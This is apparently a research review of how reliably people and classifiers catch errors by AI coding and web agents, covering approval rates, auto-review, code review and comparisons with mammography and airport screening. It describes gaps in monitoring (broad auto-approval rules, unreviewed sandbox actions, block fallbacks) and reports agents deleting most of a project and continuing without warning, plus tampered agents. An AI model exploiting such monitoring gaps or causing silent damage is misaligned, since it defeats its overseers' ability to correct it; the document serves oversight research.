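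Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three ways of summarising what the agent had done. People recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers (39%) when they saw a flowchart of its steps, 12 of 23 (52%) with a short text linked to screenshots, and 15 of 23 (65%) with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the process seemed logical, which might be why the flowchart did worst. However, each display was tested with different questions, so the checklist's questions may have been easier.

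The third study supports that suspicion. It compared the agent's ordinary display with a new one built around the checklist, and balanced the questions across the two. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, but the published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole gain came from correct answers, of which people wrongly rejected two with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

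With the new display, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took about 230 seconds instead of 271. The display also raised the average confidence of people who accepted a wrong answer from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The checklist marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the record was wrong, so the green ticks may have reassured people more than they should have.

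### Noticing an error and avoiding its harm

A person can also keep an agent from causing harm without noticing what was wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 22 people were given web tasks on pages designed to steer visitors into choices against their own interests. They did half the tasks themselves and watched recordings of an agent doing the other half. While watching, they could pause, let the agent continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

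People avoided the harm in about 85% of cases when supervising the agent and 72% when working alone, averaged over the 16 kinds of manipulation. Supervision gave better results for ten kinds, the same for four and worse for two. Each comparison had about a dozen people or fewer per condition, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance. But people noticed manipulation less often when supervising. They reported seeing none in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone.

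Tang and colleagues attribute this mainly to caution. Participants often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, which kept them out of a trap they hadn't seen. The agent's behavior may also have helped, since it could avoid a trap by taking the shortest route. Several supervisors looked only at the item the agent had picked and overlooked how the page handled the others.

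Few of these stops were substantive queries, but all the stops still prevented harm. Supervisors this cautious would probably stop some sound actions too, but the study included no harmless pages, so it could not measure how often.

Far fewer people noticed a problem in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 303 participants used agents that had been tampered with. Each participant did three tasks and was then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. When the only warning was a notice at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% could correctly describe what had gone wrong. The share who noticed something rose to 20% with a reminder beside every reply from the agent, and to 25% with an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious.

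The gap between 20% and 25% is too small to mean much. The published group sizes conflict, but on the smaller count each of these groups had 60 people, so the difference is three people. Every task contained an attack, so the experiment could not measure a false query rate. A person can also notice something odd without stopping it.

The alert helped most where people could check the suspicious output quickly. In a cover letter task, 6% of people noticed something with the opening notice and 40% did with the alert. In a web search task, the figures were 10% and 50%. In tasks that required going through travel options or emails, they were 8% or 9% with the notice and 15% with the alert. This fits Lijo's model of checking time, although each figure is based on a small number of people.

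The evidence on whether experience helps is mixed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners in Python repaired 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How much a participant had used AI agents made no detectable difference. This is the closest these experiments come to testing how months of use affect a checker, and 36 people are too few to rule out a change in either direction. Li and colleagues found that, with the opening notice, people with technical expertise noticed slightly fewer attacks than others (6.8% compared with 9.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing the subject probably helps a person test code for a defect more than it helps them suspect the agent.

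### After a visible failure, and after feedback

A visible failure would be expected to make people check the agent's next work more carefully. Dissanayake and colleagues could look for this because some participants met a silent defect directly after code that had failed its tests, while others had one correct task in between. People repaired 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after the failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a correct task.

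This result is uncertain because the 11 tasks came from just six people and the paper's counts are inconsistent. The 12 and 1 repairs add up to 13 out of 35, but elsewhere the paper gives a rate of 40% for the same 35 tasks, which means 14. If the missing repair belongs to the group of 11, a simple exact test gives a p-value of about 0.14, which is no longer significant.

The drop to 9% is also odd, because participants repaired 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If a failure only made people more careful for a while, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%. Perhaps one success after a failure makes people trust the agent more than they did at the start, but with six people, chance is at least as likely an explanation. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, not conclusive.

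The evidence for improvement between rounds is stronger. Participants did three tasks, saw the results of all three, and then did three more. They repaired 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second, and the difference remained after adjusting for which tasks they had. They got better at recognising defects, which they did in 31% of cases in the first round and 54% in the second, but they didn't check more often. In both rounds, they went beyond the required tests in about 92% of cases. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

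Seeing their results may have taught participants that passing the tests wasn't enough. One said the results made them think "there might be a trap in the questions", so they seem to have raised their estimate of how common errors are. Checkers need to make that correction if they have been judging the agent only by the errors they caught. But all the participants saw their results, and all had also practiced with the agent and the interface for three tasks. A group that did both rounds without seeing results would show how much of the gain came from practice.

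## Records from AI agents in use

Companies that make AI agents can count how often users approve, refuse or interrupt an agent's actions, across far more decisions than any experiment could include. They seldom know which of those decisions were right, so their usage records often give approval rates but almost never show what share of bad actions users caught.

### Approving 97% of prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts. In August, it gave the figure as 97%. If both figures measure the same thing, refusals more than halved in five months, from 7% to 3%. But Anthropic gave no period, sample or definition for either figure, so the rise may not be real. The number of users also doubled between January and mid-February, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and newcomers may answer prompts differently.

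Even a reliable approval rate would reveal little about attention. The share of prompts a checker refuses is

p × H + (1 − p) × F

where p is prevalence, H the catch rate and F the false query rate. Very different checkers can all refuse 3%:

| Checker | Prevalence | Catch rate | False query rate | Errors approved per 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
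| Catches most errors but also queries many sound actions | 0.2% | 60% | 2.9% | 8 |
| Refuses prompts at random | 0.2% | 3% | 3% | about 19 |
| Misses most errors and never queries a sound action | 10% | 30% | 0% | 700 |

Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but takes users' 97% approval rate as a sign that many of them approve by reflex. That may well be true, but it can't be inferred from the approval rate. If 0.2% of the prompted actions were errors, a perfect checker would approve 99.8%, so users who approve 97% would be refusing too many.

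Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an Auto-review feature in which a second agent answers the permission requests that would otherwise go to the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that the second agent approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of OpenAI's own traffic, yet denied 90.3% of the overeager actions in a synthetic test. A reviewer can therefore approve nearly everything in ordinary work and still stop most dangerous actions.

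The 99.1% comes from a sample of requests that users had approved. In the other 0.9%, the software's decision differed from the user's, and each case is either a false alarm or an error the user let through. Sorting these cases carefully would give some idea of what users miss.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work, a much higher rate than for prompts, so they don't simply agree to whatever it proposes. But unlike a prompt, a plan describes the work in ordinary language, arrives while the user is thinking about the task, and contains many choices the user might want to change. Rejecting a plan may only be a way of asking for a revision. Users probably have more reason to object to plans, in which case signal-detection theory would predict more refusals even from people who read plans and prompts equally carefully. A fairer test would plant the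 same misunderstanding, such as deleting the shared branches instead of the local ones, in some plans and some prompts.

### Approving in advance

The 97% also leaves out everything users allow without seeing a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. (It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. The combined share of users would be 48% in the first case and about 24% in the second.)

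About 62% of users have at some point turned off some or all permission prompts, either by switching on the mode that bypasses them or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. If people caught 60% of errors in sessions with prompts and none in that quarter, they would catch 45% overall, assuming errors were equally common in both kinds of session.

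Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with no permission checks.

The effect of an auto-approval rule on the remaining prompts depends on how narrow the rule is. If it covers only a code formatter, it removes sound actions from the queue, so errors make up a larger share of what the user still reviews. A rule that covers all Python commands also removes dangerous actions, and the user may keep answering harmless prompts while risky commands run without review.

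*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on 290 public reports of file misuse from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest demonstrate an attack or point out a weakness. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 the user had approved actions automatically, in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action, and six of the reports involved both problems. One person turned off delete protection in the coding tool Cursor so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

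These counts can't provide a catch rate. Somebody who stops a bad command has little reason to report it, so the collection leaves out most of the checkers' successes. The reports do give some idea of what a later check could repair. Among those that give the outcome, 40% describe data that the user could not fully recover. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it gave no warning and carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. A person who audits finished work by reading the agent's own summary could easily miss such damage.

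### Flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared the harm done in real sessions under manual approval and under auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured the severity of the harm, from overwriting a scratch file (0) through deleting rows from a live database (7) to leaking a company's entire source code (10). The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

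Harmful actions with a severity of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, and the announcement doesn't give the share of sessions that the pipeline flagged in each mode. If it flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, 63 of the manual sessions and 72 of the auto mode sessions would include serious harm. Auto mode would do worse per session if the pipeline flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often. That could happen because agents run for longer in auto mode and take more actions that might trigger a flag. If the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, the classifier's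 advantage would be larger than it looks.

Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. Users who followed such advice would have used manual approval for the work in which a mistake can reach a severity of 7. The accounts that shared their data may differ from those that didn't. The grading model may also have been wrong about what a user had asked for, perhaps more often in one mode than in the other.

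It is also uncertain how many of the harmful actions a person saw. Under manual approval, a broad rule for Python commands lets a script run without a prompt, whereas auto mode sets such rules aside and sends the command to the classifier. Some of the 6.3% may therefore reflect actions that no one was asked to review, rather than careless review. The comparison is fair evidence about manual mode as people use it, with rules like these in place, but weaker evidence about how many errors a person catches when a prompt appears.

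In March, Anthropic described auto mode as a clear improvement for people who had been bypassing permissions, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approved each action. It based that judgement on the classifier's 17% miss rate, which came from a test of only 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of these actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test left out any errors that nobody noticed.

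### What experienced users do

Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy compared users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

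Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with people no longer approving each action but intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the higher interruption rate doesn't show that they intervene more overall. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it when the prompt appears, while somebody who has turned the prompts off can only interrupt. Most interruptions also don't correct an error. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and the second was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others interrupted because they had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves (7% each).

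The experienced users may also have differed from the others from the start. The study included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it came out five months later. Reaching 750 sessions in that time takes about five a day, so the right-hand end of the curve represents unusually heavy users. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much each person changed.

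Between August and December 2025, average interventions per session by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have had fewer mistakes to correct or may have been watching less closely, and the averages fit either explanation.

People seem to be less involved when agents do harder work. In a sample of actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. A model classified the actions without access to any later checks, so the real difference may be smaller. Still, the pattern is discouraging if errors are more common in complex work, as seems likely.

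Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, is more pessimistic about repeated approval. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* (June 2026), he said that people start out doing a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. He compared them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false alarms, misses a real emergency. Brandwine gave no measurements, and he has described this kind of drift since at least 2017, long before coding agents. His prediction is consistent with the fall in detection among Anthropic's 1,053 testers, but it isn't independent evidence that detection falls.

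### When software reviews first

Automatic review changes how many actions reach a person and how many of those are errors. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the first change with 10,000 actions in Codex. The agent carries out 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and keeps it off the network. The other 720 need permission to go outside the sandbox, and in manual mode each would interrupt the user. Auto-review approves 713 and denies 7. After four of the denials, the agent finds a safer way to continue, so only three actions reach the user.

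The effect on prevalence depends on how accurate the software is. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions with 20 errors, a classifier that misses 17% of errors and wrongly blocks 0.4% of sound actions would block about 17 errors and 40 sound actions. A person reviewing the blocked actions would have 57 to read instead of 10,000, and about 29% would be errors instead of 0.2%. At that rate, the prevalence effect should largely disappear, and the person would have time to spend several minutes on each action.

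However, the person can also release errors that the classifier has blocked. The queue holds 17 errors and 40 sound actions, all already blocked, so the person adds value mainly by releasing the sound ones. A person who recognised only 60% of the errors would release nearly 7 of them, and the whole process would stop about 10 of the original 20, compared with 17 if nobody reviewed the queue. A human override therefore makes the agent more useful but can make it less safe, unless the person has information that the classifier lacks, such as what the user meant.

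In the example, the classifier misses between 3 and 4 errors, which remain among more than 9,900 allowed actions. Somebody auditing these at random would have to read about 2,900 actions, on average, for each error in the sample. Auto-review also does not check the 9,280 actions inside OpenAI's sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, or could word a request to look harmless.

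Neither company sends every blocked action to a person. Claude Code tells the agent why the classifier blocked an action and lets it try something else, returning to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the classifier blocked 0.4% of acceptable actions at random, the chance of it blocking any given three in a row would be about 1 in 16 million, and reaching twenty blocks would take 5,000 acceptable actions on average. A person who gets a prompt after that many blocks therefore has good reason to suspect that the agent is persistently trying something it shouldn't.

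False blocks don't really occur at random, though. An agent that retries the same legitimate command in slightly different ways may be wrongly blocked three times for the same reason. The fallback also doesn't help when the classifier allows a single dangerous action. And the person has to take over a session they may not have been following, perhaps after hours without a prompt. Neither company's account reports how often people approve the actions that reach them this way. That figure would be useful if somebody also checked whether the people's decisions were right.

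A classifier's block rate is no better a measure of its value than an approval rate. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, and cites this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But with a false block rate of 0.4%, a classifier that checked about 26 sound actions per session would block at least one of them in about 10% of sessions. Someone would have to examine the blocked actions to find out how many were blocked correctly.

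### Reviewing twice as much code

There are longer records of code review than of approval prompts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

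The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only to 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the company increasingly relied on software:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
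| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. As the volume of code grew, the reviews with comments covered a much smaller share of it. If the percentages and the growth in volume refer to the same months, about nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review.

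Despite this, the usual signs of quality hardly changed. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. They also looked for bug fixes in the week after a developer merged code that the company had labelled as AI-authored. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a fix than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. The developers seem to have been busier overall, without noticeably more to repair.

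None of this shows that human checking stayed equally effective. A merge rate measures the share of pull requests that passed review, and it can hold steady because review has become easier to pass. Reverts are more informative because they happen after somebody notices a failure. But the number of defects that get through depends on how many the authors introduce as well as how many the reviewers catch. If 50 in 1,000 pull requests have a serious defect and reviewers catch 60% of them, 20 get through. The same number get through if better tools reduce the 50 to 30 and reviewers catch only a third. The automated reviewers may also have caught defects that people used to catch. He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop, and note that counting reverts misses defects that surface slowly or never lead to a revert.

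Some evidence suggests that people took AI-authored code at least as seriously as other code. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. After June 2025, AI-authored changes were about as likely as others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. The delay might come from closer reading, but it could also come from waiting or harder tasks.

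Results from a wider sample are less reassuring. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the code repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI. Throughout the study period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no detectable AI use. The rate for pull requests with detectable AI use was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers were writing only 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had for code in early 2024. The figure for other code was 46%, so reviewers were commenting less on both kinds of code, although some of the other code may have involved undetected AI use.

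Comments per line can fall because the code gets wordier. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. If reviewers had written the same number of comments per pull request, the rate per line would have dropped to about 57% of its earlier level. A similar change at the 224 organisations would explain much, but not all, of the decline.

Reviewers are aware of the pressure that high volume puts on them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) links the growing volume to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. It also describes StrongDM, a company that has stopped human code review and tells its agents that people must not review the code. People therefore catch nothing at that stage, and safety depends on the tests and automated reviewers that replace them.

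### The last file in the list

Reviewers already gave some files more attention than others when people wrote the code. Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli (2022), in *First Come First Served*, analysed comments on 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Files near the top of a pull request's file list received more comments than those further down, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as the number of added lines. The most popular review tools list files alphabetically, so a file's name can affect how much scrutiny it gets.

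Later files might have drawn fewer comments because they had fewer problems, so Fregnan and colleagues ran an experiment that swapped the positions of files with known defects. The odds of finding one type of defect were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. If 60% of reviewers found the defect in the first file, for example, about 35% would find it in the last. Position made no difference for the other type. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), a later study of file order, reports that its 106 participants spent significantly less time on later files.

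Reviewers may have read the later files more quickly, which was enough to find one defect but not the other. The difference between the two defects counts against the idea that they stopped before the end, since anyone who never opened the last file would miss both. If they did speed up, a reviewer's overall catch rate could hide a large decline for errors that take careful reading to find.

Agents don't necessarily make this problem worse. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew in lines but not in files, so the file lists didn't get longer. But reviewers had twice as many lists to read, and the experiment doesn't show how much reviewers catch in the last file of their tenth pull request of the day.

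## Airport and breast-cancer screening in practice

Breast-screening programmes eventually learn about many of the errors their checkers miss, but software companies rarely do. If a specialist passes a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) that shows a cancer, the woman will often develop symptoms and be diagnosed within a few years. Airports seldom learn about a weapon that got through, so many of them insert fictional weapons into X-ray images of bags and count how many their screeners catch. Both also log the time of each decision, so researchers can track how detection changes during ordinary working sessions.

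### Reading in the opposite order

In England, two specialists read each woman's mammograms, in batches of about 35 women. Either can propose recalling the woman for further tests, which is the equivalent of a query. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. Both readers normally take the batch in the same order, so if their attention fades along the way, both are least attentive to the same women's mammograms.

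Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether having the two readers start from opposite ends of a batch helps, since a woman near the end for one reader would then be near the start for the other. For a year at each of 46 screening centres, software randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers.

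| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers found | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For cancers, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.2 fewer to 0.4 more per 1,000 women, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect 0.5 more.

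This result alone isn't strong evidence that readers stayed attentive, because reversing the order would hardly help even if their attention declined. Suppose each reader's catch rate falls steadily from 85% to 75% over a batch, and their misses are otherwise unrelated. Together, the two readers would miss 4.08% of cancers when reading in the same order and 3.92% when reading in opposite orders. The reversal would catch one more cancer in every 600, or about 10 more among the 600,000 women in each group, which is far too few to detect. The catch rate would have had to fall by about 55 percentage points within a batch to produce the gain the researchers hoped for.

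Taylor-Phillips and colleagues provided better evidence in an analysis they added after the trial, which compared how often the first reader found a cancer at each position in the batch. The odds were 1.3% lower for the 40th woman than for the first, with a confidence interval from 7% lower to 5% higher. A woman's place in the batch should be unrelated to whether she has cancer, so if readers find cancers at a steady rate throughout the batch, they are catching a steady share of those present. If readers caught 80% of cancers at the start, the interval implies that they still caught at least about 74% by the 40th woman.

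The share of women that a reader wanted to recall fell by more than a quarter, from 6.4% to 4.6%, while readers found about as many cancers as before.

### Two hundred women without a break

Forty mammogram readings take 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for attention to fade, but readers often go straight from one batch to the next. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the trial's time records to join these batches into longer sessions. They counted 20 minutes without a decision as a break and followed readers through the mammograms of up to 200 women after each break, which takes most readers more than two hours.

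They found no significant change in the number of cancers readers detected. Of the 1,069,566 women, 2,046 developed symptoms of a breast cancer within three years of a clear screening result. They counted these cancers as misses, though some will have grown after the screening. The share of cancers that readers caught didn't change significantly either.

| Women read since the last break | Share recalled | Seconds per woman |
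|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 |

After a break, readers were slower and more willing to recall women, which partly reversed the trend. Breaks in this programme therefore seem to increase false recalls without noticeably increasing the number of cancers detected.

"No significant change" is consistent with a small decline. The estimated odds of finding a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five more women, with a confidence interval from a 0.6% fall to a 0.08% rise. Compounded over 200 women, that is a fall of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

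Signal-detection theory would also predict a small fall in the catch rate. Readers wrongly recalled 4.7% of the women without cancer among the first 30 of the working day, and 3.5% of those in positions 91 to 200. If this drop came only from readers becoming stricter, with no change in d′, a catch rate of 80% would fall to about 76%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the loss could be even smaller, because English readers recall women on such slight evidence that a stricter criterion mostly spares women who have nothing wrong. They also think readers stop searching each image sooner as the session goes on, as in the quitting-threshold model.

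A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, did find a decline, with readers detecting 5% fewer cancers and making 19% fewer false recalls over the first 100 cases in a session. The two countries' results don't necessarily conflict, because the English interval allows a fall of up to 11% over 100 women. The Norwegian data came from ordinary records, with no trial software to detect whether radiologists were putting difficult cases aside for later, and didn't include the cancers that readers missed.

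Even with this uncertainty, the English data are the strongest evidence that a catch rate can stay steady within a session. The readers were doing their normal work on real patients, about 1% of whom had cancer. The order of the batches was randomly reversed, and recalls and reading times fell as readers worked in either direction. The cause was therefore the reader's progress through the batch, not differences between the women at the start and end of the list.

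Readers chose their own breaks, so the longest sessions may come from people who still felt fresh. The researchers found that recalls and reading times fell in the same way in sessions of every length, but they didn't report the same check for cancer detection. A steady catch rate can also still be low. At the American hospital where researchers inserted known cases into clinical work, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.

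### What a second reader adds

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two people read without seeing each other's decisions. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer.

The first reader found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women, and the second reader found another 0.83, an increase of 13%. The first reader wrongly recalled nearly four women for each cancer found, while the second reader's additional recalls included more than six false ones for each extra cancer.

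If the two readers were equally good and their misses were unrelated, these numbers would mean that each caught about 87% of the cancers and that both missed only about 13 cancers in the series. The true number is probably much higher. In the English data, about 1.9 women per 1,000 had a cancer diagnosed within three years of a clear result, or about 190 women in a group this size. If at least a fifth of those cancers were visible at screening, the two readers together missed at least 38, about three times as many as independent readers would. This is probably because some cancers are hard for everybody to see.

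A second reader doesn't have to increase false recalls. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, which covers 401,682 women in England, the first reader wanted to recall 9.57% of women at their first screening and the second 8.86%. After a third reader or a group settled the disagreements, the programme recalled 7.52%. At later screenings, the figures were 3.90%, 3.61% and 3.01%. Overall, the programme recalled about 22% fewer women than if it had followed the first reader. However, whoever settles a disagreement can wrongly overrule the one reader who saw the cancer.

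The order-reversal trial also allows a comparison of blinded and unblinded second readers. In 16 of the 46 centres, second readers couldn't see the first decision, and in the others they could look it up. Both kinds of centre found cancer in 0.88% of women, and they recalled 4.2% and 4.1% of women. Laboratory experiments on second checkers suggest that people catch somewhat less when they can see a colleague's verdict. That effect may have been too small to show up here, or it may not have occurred, perhaps because the programme tells readers to judge independently and few look up the first decision. The centres weren't assigned at random, so differences between their patients or staff could also have hidden an effect.

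### Software that sorts and marks mammograms

The MASAI trial in Sweden compared standard double reading with a procedure that uses AI. According to Lund University, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them to check. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier results, which showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers found. If reading work means the number of readings, about 12 women in 100 still had two readers.

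*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results, published in January. These add interval cancers, which screening didn't find and a doctor diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. According to HealthDay (2026), the trial randomised 105,934 women, and interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 with standard reading.

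That 12% reduction, which ecancer presents as a benefit of AI, amounts to about 82 women compared with 93, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial's formal conclusion was that AI-supported reading was no worse than standard reading by this measure, which is still impressive given how much less human work it required.

The evidence for a higher catch rate with AI is stronger. Standard reading caught 73.8% of cancers, and the other published figures imply that reading with AI caught about 80%. epocrates reports a p-value of 0.031 for the difference. It also reports that 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a clear result in both groups.

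The benefit of the additional catches is less certain. With AI, radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years under standard reading. Some would have caused harm later, and finding them early may save lives. Others may have grown so slowly that the woman would never have noticed them. Counting both kinds as catches makes the catch rate look better than it would if only harmful cancers counted.

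A radiologist still read every mammogram, including those with a low risk score, so the trial did not test leaving low-risk cases to software alone. epocrates calls the procedure "AI-enabled single reading", but the women with the highest scores still had two readers. The trial also can't separate the effect of sorting from the effect of the marks. Sorting alone might lower the catch rate for low-risk women, because cancers are rarer among them and there is no second reader, while the marks could help radiologists find cancers they would have overlooked.

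For people who check AI agents, the sorting may be the more useful idea. Software could decide how many people see each action, rather than whether anyone sees it. That only works if there are few enough actions for someone to read them all.

### Fictional weapons at airports

Threat image projection adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which images have been altered. After the screener's decision, the system reveals the fictional threat and records a hit or a miss. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that airports use the technique to show screeners threats more often, give them feedback and find those who need more training. Under European rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must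 retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again.

At the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught an average of 88% of the fictional threats. They may catch a smaller share of real ones. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and after adjusting for having sampled extra misses, they found that 34% looked unrealistic in some way. Sometimes the threat seemed to pass through another object, and sometimes it was somewhere no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those in bags.

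If screeners caught every unrealistic threat, an average of 88% would mean they caught about 82% of the realistic ones. The greater danger is that they learn to look for signs that a threat is fake. Their scores could then rise while their chance of finding a real weapon stayed the same or fell.

### Minutes at the screen and bags per minute

Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used an airport's records of these fictional threats to track screeners' hit rates for up to 30 minutes. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) summarise the results in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*. When screeners handled fewer than about 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate stayed stable. Above that rate, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the share of threats they missed about doubled, from 6% to 13%.

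Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month field study at another international airport. They randomly assigned screeners either to the usual sessions of about 20 minutes or to sessions of up to an hour, which screeners could end whenever they felt tired. The self-paced sessions lasted about 35 minutes on average. The analysis covered 41 screeners and 436,512 images, of which about 2% contained a fictional threat.

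The two groups had almost the same hit rate, 85.5% with longer sessions and 85.7% with the usual ones. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate held steady when the load (images per minute) was low or average and fell when it was high. Only about 15% of images came under high load, so limiting the load would have raised the overall hit rate very little. Differences between individual screeners mattered more than five times as much as time on task, load, date and time of day combined.

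This is also one of the few studies that followed the same checkers for months. Over the four months, the hit rate rose in the group with longer sessions and showed no detectable change in the group with shorter sessions. Neither group showed signs of growing complacency, but both received immediate feedback on every fictional threat, and the estimates for the group with shorter sessions were imprecise.

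Both airport studies measured load as the number of images a screener got through each minute, so a screener who rushes raises their own load. Some of the decline at high load may therefore come from screeners who were hurrying for their own reasons rather than from crowds of passengers. Busy periods may also bring different bags, although Buser and colleagues allowed for the time of day.

### Covert tests of the checkpoint

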